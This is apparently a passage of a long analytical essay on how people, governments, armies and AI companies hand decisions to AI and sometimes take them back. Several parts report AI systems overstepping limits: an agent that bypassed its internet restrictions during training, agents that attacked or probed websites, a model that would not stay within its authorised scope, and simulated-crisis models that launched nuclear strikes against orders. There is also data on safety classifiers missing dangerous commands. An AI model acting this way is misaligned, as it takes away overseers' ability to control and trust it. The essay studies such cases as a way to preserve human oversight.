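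Rivals may be more useful for revealing one another's aims. A company whose AI competes with the official's would gladly tell her which claims her AI's maker profits from. She can understand a conflict of interest without being an expert on disability, and in the example, knowing about it raised her score from 66 to 81. Rivals would not help if they shared the same interest, such as having people rely on AI.

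If the number of claims persuades people more than their accuracy does, competition for users could also favor the AI that makes the most claims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equally persuasive AI, the companies that build it could decide which positions it argues for. Oberman compares building users' reliance on AI to charging low prices to attract customers, then raising them once switching is hard. AI companies might likewise compete fiercely for new users and take advantage of existing ones.

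Track records are most useful when decisions are frequent and their results soon become clear. They are a poor guide to rare disasters. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a disastrous recommendation each time has a 37% chance of making none in 1,000 decisions (0.999^1000). Track records are also a poor guide to loyalty, because a manager who plans to steal from an heir has good reason to be honest until he controls the bank accounts.

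Independent checks would avoid some of these problems. The official could write down her own judgement before she sees the AI's, and her office could decide a random sample of claims from scratch, using evidence that did not come from the AI. Officials could also insist on short, slow answers, since the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, they could refuse any proposal without evidence they could check. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, as when a simple program verifies every step of a proof that no mathematician had thought of. But nobody can check in advance that a treaty will keep the peace for 50 years, and governments would most want a superintelligent adviser for decisions like that.

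When an eight-year-old inherits a fortune, he doesn't have to choose who runs it. Trustees usually manage the money until he grows up, and a court can remove them if they steal it. The court can do this because its judges and accountants understand money about as well as the trustees do. People who relied on a far more capable AI would need a body that could judge the AI equally well. If that body were made up of other AIs, people would have to decide whether to trust those too.

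## How much individuals want control, and when they give it up

People who cannot tell whether an AI's decisions are good might still refuse to hand over control, because they would rather decide for themselves. Economists have found that people will usually pay a little to make their own decisions. Outside the laboratory, people readily hand small decisions to an AI that has done well for them, and some ask it to make very personal decisions.

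### What people will pay to decide for themselves

People may refuse to delegate because they expect to do better on their own, so an experiment has to separate that expectation from the desire to decide. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this by asking people to value the same prospects twice. At first, a participant could run a project herself or let a partner run it. Whoever ran it chose between versions of the project and paid for effort, which made success more likely. The participant also stated the minimum effort she required from her partner before letting him run it. At exactly that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

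Later, the experimenters offered her two lotteries with the same chances and payoffs as those two arrangements, but with nothing to decide, and asked how much money each was worth to her. Suppose she valued the one that matched her own control at 20 and the one that matched her partner's at 23. She had treated the two arrangements as equally good when one included the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 3 to her. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the lotteries stated the chances of success. Most participants valued the right to decide, and on average the lotteries that matched a partner's control were worth about 17% more to them than those that matched their own.

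In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), each participant could bet on answering a quiz question correctly herself or on a partner answering a different one correctly. Participants also estimated how likely they and their partners were to answer correctly. Based on those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

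The working-paper version, *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the task in more detail, though its totals differ slightly. The 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main conditions, they looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They then made ten choices about whose answer would earn them $20 if correct, with their own estimates on the screen. A participant who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, but still bet on herself, gave up $1 in expected winnings (5% of $20).

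Overconfidence explained much of what looked like a wish for control. Participants would have bet on themselves half the time if they had held accurate beliefs and wanted only money. In the working paper, they did so 59.9% of the time, and overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess. This matters for AI because people who saw an AI beat them every week might stop overrating themselves but still dislike having it decide.

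Participants were also less likely to favor themselves when doing so meant accepting much worse odds. When they estimated that their own and their partner's chances of success were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. The average participant kept control until the partner was about 3 to 6 points more likely to succeed, depending on how this limit is inferred from participants' choices. People varied a lot, though. Many would not accept worse odds to keep control, and a few accepted worse odds to avoid having it.

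A premium of this size would not be enough to justify keeping control from a much more capable AI. The benefits official who is right 60% of the time would have to give up 30 percentage points of accuracy to avoid relying on an AI that is right 90% of the time. In the two-firm example, an owner who kept control gave up at least 29% of what she could have earned, roughly twice the most that the average participant paid. Some people would pay that much, but competition might put their firms out of business.

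### Distrusting algorithms and following them

Participants in these experiments were deciding whether to rely on another person. The best-known work on relying on machines began with statistical models much simpler than today's AI. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants could earn money by relying on either their own forecasts or a model's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm performs better.

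A 2018 study found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed to make mattered little. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be the author of a result. That would explain why even a small adjustment helps, since it makes the result partly theirs.

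The wish for control may not prevent a handover if a small amount of control satisfies people. A bank could let AI set the interest rate on every loan and allow each loan officer to adjust it by a tenth of a percentage point. If that satisfied the officers, the bank could give AI nearly all effective control over lending without much resistance, and the officers might sincerely say that they had not given up control.

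In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked people for estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters were an exception, and lost accuracy by giving the algorithm's advice too little weight.

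The two findings are compatible because the experiments gave participants different choices. In the 2015 experiments, participants had to choose whether they or the model would be in charge, often after seeing the model fail. Logg's participants usually hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they could follow its advice as much or as little as they liked. People may therefore accept a machine as an adviser well before they accept it as a decision-maker. But once they follow nearly all of its advice, it effectively has most of the control.

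### Asking AI what to do

Many people now ask AI about matters that no experimenter would assign a monetary value to. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy.

In the study, a person is disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic growth above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't have. Or she might ask it to write her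 a public comment that turns out not to express what she thinks.

Researchers rarely know a stranger's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen. It also looks for signs that they did, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude wrote.

| What an AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
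|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to it | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 of them. The last column probably misses many cases, because a user who regrets following advice may never come back to mention it. The classifications are also rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

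About 8% of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software, even though people might be expected to guard their personal and moral choices most closely. In some of the worst cases, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. They kept this up for 50 to 100 exchanges or more and changed little of what Claude wrote. Others asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong, and rarely questioned the answer.

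The contrast between topics is less striking because the figures do not include people who would never discuss their marriage with an AI, and because the study does not count leaving a technical task to AI as disempowerment. The low rate for software therefore does not mean that programmers keep more decisions for themselves.

The researchers distinguish disempowerment from deference because letting someone else decide can be reasonable. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put another person in charge. They consider deference disempowering only if it leaves someone with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS.

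A woman who let Claude plan her whole life would therefore not count as disempowered if that life suited her values, although her conversations would probably count as having severe potential for disempowerment. A man who made every decision himself, but based them all on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, would count as disempowered. Because the definition concerns whether people's choices are informed and their own, the study is useful evidence on whether a handover would be voluntary. The low rates of severe potential also suggest that few people leave many personal decisions to Claude in a single conversation. They are less reassuring about handovers at work, because people could leave any amount of technical work to AI without raising those rates.

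In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but still above average when users had come to believe something false. This makes sense, because a false belief feels true to the person who holds it, and people can withdraw their trust only after they notice that something has gone wrong.

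The researchers suggest that the high ratings may reveal a weakness in training AI on people's short-term preferences, or "a robust human desire to defer". We can't tell which from the ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that gave the decision back to them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed in that time.

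Some users had little choice about relying on AI. Potential for disempowerment was more common among users who were in distress or already relied heavily on Claude. About a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance came from people whose support from friends, family or professionals had collapsed. These people may have turned to AI without preferring it to a person, like a patient who consults ChatGPT because no doctor is available.

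### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers give up a different kind of decision. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Each request let the user keep a little control or give it up. Anthropic says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they face this choice very often.

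Experienced users let AI agents run without approvals more often than newer users did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, studied millions of interactions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked, and people who were cautious from the start may have been more likely to stop using the tool.

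But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the share of its turns they interrupted rising from about 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, much like the supervision Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. As long as they can tell when to step in, they are delegating and keep effective control.

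People also intervened less as the results improved. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company thinks people still give the agent less freedom than it could handle. This supports Altman's prediction that people's trust in AI will grow more slowly than its capabilities. But the fall in interventions suggests that people do come to trust AI within months when the work is going well.

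People who keep approving each step may not be exercising much control either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests so often that they stop checking them closely. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The 25% of sessions that start with the requests switched off are better evidence that people give up control.

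To find out whether people were really checking requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

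An AI classifier that checks commands automatically blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It missed 6 that a person had caught. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human veto would have added less than one percentage point. This is one of the clearest cases so far of people having the formal right to refuse but hardly affecting the outcome. However, the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If its misses were independent, it would let at least one of ten dangerous commands through 69% of the time (1 − 0.89^10).

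The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the computers and projects were not their own. Anthropic also published these results to justify making the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. Developers who had not chosen a setting therefore stopped approving commands one by one unless they changed it back. This may well make them safer, but many of them never decided to give up approving commands.

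Anthropic's own staff have made the same change. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the company how they run Claude Code safely, he learned that "almost every single person uses auto mode". They presumably understand the risks better than most users, and they still prefer to have AI check Claude's actions. However, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

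### When people keep control

People seem to keep a decision for themselves more often when they understand the issue and have a view about it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan may determine what the finished program will do, which users care about and can judge, while a single command is usually one of hundreds of technical steps. The gap may partly reflect plans needing correction more often, rather than people taking more care. Still, the same people can be passive about one kind of decision and assertive about another. A system that asked them about fewer, larger decisions might leave them with more effective control than one that asked about everything.

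People also take control back when they see a system make mistakes, as they did in the 2015 forecasting experiments. This protects them best from failures that show up quickly, such as a program crashing. It would not protect someone whose AI had given her a flattering but false picture of her marriage, or a government whose AI had chosen a slightly worse economic policy for ten years.

Routine and good past results encourage people to give up control. Time pressure probably does too, since Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a hurried superior will approve more proposals unchecked. The evidence for this is only indirect. The testers became less careful as requests accumulated, but they may have been bored rather than hurried. Emergencies might differ, because people in danger often pay close attention.

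It is less clear that people keep control of personal and moral choices. Many insist on a human doctor or judge, but some of Claude's users ask it to settle questions that others would refuse to discuss with it. The same person could object to an AI judge and still ask a chatbot whether to get divorced. People may hold on to such choices when someone imposes an AI on them, but give up the choices when they are lonely, distressed or unsure of themselves.

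High stakes give people more reason to check the work, but also more reason to rely on whoever is most competent. Hardly anyone facing a murder charge would turn down a good lawyer, but most defendants would still want to decide whether to plead guilty. If people treated AI the same way, they would hand over the work and keep a few decisions that they thought of as theirs. How much control they kept would then depend on whether they understood those decisions well enough to disagree with the AI.

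### From $20 bets to large decisions

The experiments do not show how the control premium grows with the stakes. In the working paper, the average participant would give up at most $1.19 to stay in control of a bet. If the premium stayed near that amount, it would not affect who anyone with a $500,000 pension chose to manage the money. If people gave up 15% of whatever was at stake, the same person would sacrifice $75,000 to stay in control. Both possibilities fit what people did with $20, but they have very different implications for whether people would hand control to an AI.

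Giving up control for good also differs from giving it up for one round. A participant who relied on her partner's answer could rely on her own in the next round, but someone who handed her affairs to an AI and lost the ability to manage them would give up every later choice as well. She might value those choices far more than the sum of what she would pay for each, because together they determine whether she runs her own life. The small premiums in these experiments therefore don't show that people would give up political freedom for little in return, and many people have risked their lives for it.

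Groups may value control differently from individuals. In a related experiment that gave decision rights to teams, those that reached decisions smoothly valued the rights much less than individuals did, and often hardly at all, while teams that argued valued them very highly. A divided parliament might therefore fight harder to keep control of a decision than a board of directors who all agree, although both are very different from a small group of students in a laboratory.

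People's choices when little is at stake are therefore a poor guide to how they would vote on putting AI in charge of their country, but a better guide to how they would act in a gradual handover, where most steps would be small. Suppose an official approves 200 AI-drafted letters a day, and rewriting one would take her ten minutes. She might care a great deal about who governs and still not rewrite a letter that is probably fine. After a few years, the AI could be setting much of her department's policy through the wording of those letters, though she would never have faced a large decision that she could refuse.

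## What governments, armies and companies have delegated and taken back

A government, army or company usually has to issue an order, sign a contract or change a rule to hand over decisions, whereas an official can start relying on AI to write her letters without telling anyone. This makes it easier to find out what the institution gave up, who could still overrule the system, and whether it later took the decisions back. So far, some institutions have handed over less than they announced. Others have taken decisions back, mostly while they could still manage without the system.

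### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI called Diella, after the Albanian word for sun. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Diella was to oversee all public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private firms. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", because nobody could bribe or intimidate an AI. AP (2025) reported that Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services.

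Rama's main argument for the handover was that AI would be harder to corrupt than people, rather than that it would have better judgement. The experiments on the control premium are less relevant to this argument, because their participants were deciding whether to give up their own choices. Someone who would never let an AI run her business might be glad to see one replace an official who takes bribes.

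Diella never legally became a minister. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, and Rama gave its avatar the floor for a speech in parliament, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports. Two Albanian civil society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), complained that the government had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis.

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that the decrees set no general rule it could review and that the MPs had no standing to bring a dispute about other institutions' powers. But it also described Diella as a data-processing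 platform with no legal personality, no capacity to act independently and no seat in the cabinet. The court said that using AI cannot transfer or replace officials' legal powers, and that officials stay responsible for what they do with it. They must also be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data.

Two judges dissented, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). They wanted the court to decide the case on its merits. They argued that a minister must be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility, and they did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. They have a point, because even a title with no legal force could leave a company that lost a contract unsure whom to hold responsible, and a prime minister might be tempted to encourage the confusion.

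Diella's real powers seem to have been small. A year after the announcement, Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that its role in tenders was unclear and that it was still in development. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. It does do a lot of clerical work. According to a video message its avatar presented in November 2026, quoted in 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it had had over 3 million interactions with citizens and helped with more than 160,000 stamped documents, while procurement was still to come.

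Pérez also reports a corruption inquiry into the agency that built Diella. Whatever the inquiry finds, Rama's argument has a weakness. Although nobody can bribe a program, someone can bribe the people who build it, choose its data or write the tender conditions it checks. Albanians would still have to trust those people, who might be harder to watch than the officials they replaced.

Rama has since retreated from his original plan. When he presented a new procurement system in November 2026, he said technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to the original idea, and anyone with concerns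 could check it by hand.

This is only weak evidence that governments take decisions back, because Diella had apparently made few or none of these decisions. Rama also seems to think that people will not need the manual checks for long. He described a phase in which losing bidders would want to see every page themselves, and hoped they would then accept that the winners deserved to win. If he is right, bidders will still be able to check but will gradually stop doing so.

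Other governments have promised from the start to keep people in charge. The Spanish government's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) tells public bodies that AI does not replace human decisions and that the final administrative decision always rests with people. This does more to keep people formally in charge than to ensure that they control the decision in practice.

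### Would voters choose an AI politician?

Rama announced Diella's promotion after winning an election, so Albanians never voted on it. In a 2019 *European Tech Insights* survey by IE University in Spain, about 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Of the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

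The two results do not show that support doubled in two years, because the questions were different. The 2019 survey asked about an AI making important decisions for the country. The 2021 survey asked about giving an AI an unspecified number of seats in a parliament, where people might still outvote it. That proposal also cut the number of politicians, which many people would like whoever replaced them. Neither question covered AI that only advises politicians, or whether voters could remove the AI if they disliked the results. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI, and opinion may have changed a great deal since.

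A few voters have been able to choose candidates who promised AI a role in their decisions. In the British general election of July 2024, a businessman stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and promised to follow the views that an AI collected from local people. He got 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total. The next month, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make his decisions and got about 3%. These results don't show much, because unknown candidates usually do badly whatever they promise, but they are a reminder that people can more easily support an idea in a poll than vote for it.

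### Algorithms that governments withdrew

Governments have also let much simpler programs make decisions, and some of these arrangements have since ended. In 2020, the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. Teachers predicted each student's grades, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the predictions to fit each school's past results. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades. Individual students had little chance of overturning a grade, but ministers could abandon the whole system, and they did so after four days of protests. Students could then use their teachers' grades instead.

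Australia took much longer to abandon its Robodebt scheme. From 2016, its welfare agency used a program to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The program spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared it with what they had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. Officials used to check such cases before demanding money, but under the new scheme she had to prove the debt wrong.

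A tribunal could overrule the agency in individual cases. In 2017, a tribunal member found that the agency had no legal basis for relying on income averaging alone, but the agency did not appeal and kept doing this in other cases. It stopped only in late 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court, and later agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

These cases show that governments can take decisions back from a machine, but this may be rarer than the cases suggest. A student could see that her grade was lower than her teacher had predicted, and a welfare claimant knew what she had earned, but people harmed by a more capable AI might have nothing to compare its decision with. Newspapers also report scandals more than they report systems that work fairly well, and governments have little reason to take decisions back from those systems.

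### Faster decisions in war

Armies automate decisions partly because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries could identify threats and choose targets largely automatically. Their crews could overrule them but had little time to do so and had been trained to trust the software. One battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. About ten days later, another shot down an American jet, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But the army kept the Patriot because it could hardly defend itself against missiles without so much automation.

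Commanders now face pressure for speed too. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, known as JADC2, has three parts: sense, make sense and act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes AI as central to the second part, where it organises and analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. Defence contractors also sell systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose how to carry out a strike.

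A commander could approve every strike and still lose much of her effective control if an AI chooses which targets she sees. Suppose it examines 1,000 possible targets and shows her the three it considers most urgent, and she has two minutes to respond. The AI has in effect decided about the other 997. She could ask to see more, but an enemy with a faster system might strike first.

Some experiments suggest that armies should be careful about delegating to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2024 study in which five language models played military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated crises. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, and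 some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The models knew only what the researchers told them about an invented world, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the studies are weak evidence of how a current model would behave in a real command centre. But they show that an AI that usually recommends peace can still be a dangerous adviser, because one nuclear strike could outweigh hundreds of sensible recommendations.

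### The statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that does not legally bind either country and provides for no inspections or penalties. Biden left office two months later. Russia and the other nuclear powers were not part of the agreement.

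The statement probably required little new from the United States, since the country's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It may still have been useful, because each government has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes the other won't, and a public promise makes it a little more embarrassing to automate them later.

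Leaders also have their own reasons to keep this decision. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union worried that an American attack could kill its leaders before they could order a response. It built Perimeter, a system that could help launch a retaliatory strike if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Soviet planners considered making the system fully automatic but, despite intense competition, left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. However, the crew would have had only minutes to decide and little information beyond what the system gave them.

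Even if every government kept its promise, AI could strongly influence a nuclear decision by shaping what a president believes is happening. One aim of JADC2 is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network that uses AI to interpret information. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the warning. An officer whose only source was an AI that had already combined the satellite and radar data might have no separate evidence to check its conclusion against.

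It would also be hard to turn the statement into a treaty that countries could enforce. Inspectors under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a comparable way to verify AI systems. Binding treaties can also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, did in February 2026.

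### AI that leads AI research

AI companies have some of the strongest reasons to delegate to AI, and they understand its risks unusually well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic classifies this work as AL4, a level of automation in which Claude leads and people supervise.

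How much control this leaves people depends on how closely they supervise the work. One researcher might read the results of every experiment before Claude starts the next, while another might only look at a summary at the end of the week. The first would know much more about when to step in. Anthropic's staff can presumably stop the work at any time, so this is delegation rather than a full handover, provided that they still understand the work well enough to know when to stop it.

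The figure also comes from Anthropic itself, and the company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Those models could misjudge who led a project, for example if they had a full record of what Claude did but no record of a conversation in which two researchers had the main idea. A high number is good advertising for Anthropic's product and supports the company's warnings about the speed of AI development.

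Any such percentage depends on how the work is counted. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks. AI leads 26 that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 that each take eight hours. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours (26 of 618). If the AI's tasks took eight hours each and the people's took one, AI would lead about 74% of the hours. Neither calculation accounts for who chose the tasks, which may matter most for control.

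Still, the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations always hand over work slowly. Even if the true figure were half as large, Anthropic would have let AI take the lead on a substantial share of its research in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an AI company is a special case. Unlike hospital staff, its employees build the tool themselves, need no regulator's approval to use it in research, and can usually run a failed experiment without harming anyone.

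### Calls to slow down, and a pause

People inside the AI companies have also pushed for restraint. In July 2026, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. There is no evidence that the letter led to any of this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, also in July, and that would have worried executives even without the letter.

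Employees cannot overrule their company, but they can resign, and the company needs them for now. They probably have more leverage now than they will later, as do workers who strike before AI can do their jobs.

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

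OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Soon afterwards, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up speed to regain control, even when its rivals might catch up, but weaker evidence that the control will last. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The incident that led to the September pause happened about three weeks after that run started. A company can take back some of an AI's freedom each time something goes wrong and still give it more freedom over the year.

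### A ban on firing by AI alone

Governments can also stop companies from handing over particular decisions. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, 2026). He had vetoed a similar bill the year before, saying it was too broad. Employers have had little time to respond to the new law, so there is little evidence yet of whether it will change who actually makes these decisions.

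European data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machines when they seriously affect someone. A Dutch case shows how employers might try to satisfy such a law without giving people much control. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud argued that software had effectively fired them. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber because it had not shown that the reviews were much more than symbolic.

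The ruling is encouraging because the judges considered what the reviewers had actually done, not just whether they had the formal right to decide. But the drivers needed lawyers and years of litigation to get it. A manager who had 30 seconds to approve each dismissal might satisfy a badly written law. A better law could require the manager to speak to the worker, see evidence that did not come from the AI, and give her own reasons.

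California's ban also works like a fine on firms that hand over control. A company that prefers human decision-makers no longer has to worry about Californian rivals undercutting it, though it might still worry about those in other states.

### Could they afford to stop?

These reversals were possible partly because people still had an alternative to the automated system. England's schools had already submitted their teachers' grades, so the government could replace the algorithm's results almost at once. Patriot crews had no comparable substitute, and the army gave them more say while keeping the automation. This fits the theory that control becomes harder to recover as dependence grows.

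Robodebt fits this pattern less well, and it shows that an institution can be slow to take back decisions it still knows how to make. Australia could have stopped it in 2017 without technical difficulty, since officials had done the same checks for years. But the government had counted on the money it expected to recover, and admitting that the method was unlawful would have been embarrassing.

OpenAI lost time and probably money when it paused, but few outsiders could have depended on a model that was still in training. If hospitals, banks and armies had been using that model for daily decisions, a pause would have cut off services that people needed, and customers might have sued to stop it.

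Anthropic could probably go back to having people lead nearly all of its research, because people were doing so in February 2026 and most of them presumably remember how. Its research would continue, but more slowly. Going back might be much harder in 2036, when many of its researchers could have spent their whole careers supervising AI.

There is not yet a good case of an institution taking back decisions after relying on advanced AI for many years. The nearest evidence comes from failures of ordinary computer systems. In May 2021, a cyberattack by criminals forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals kept treating emergencies but cancelled many appointments. Restoring nearly all the systems took about four months. Doctors and nurses had lost the use of their records and scheduling software, but they could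 still diagnose and treat patients themselves.
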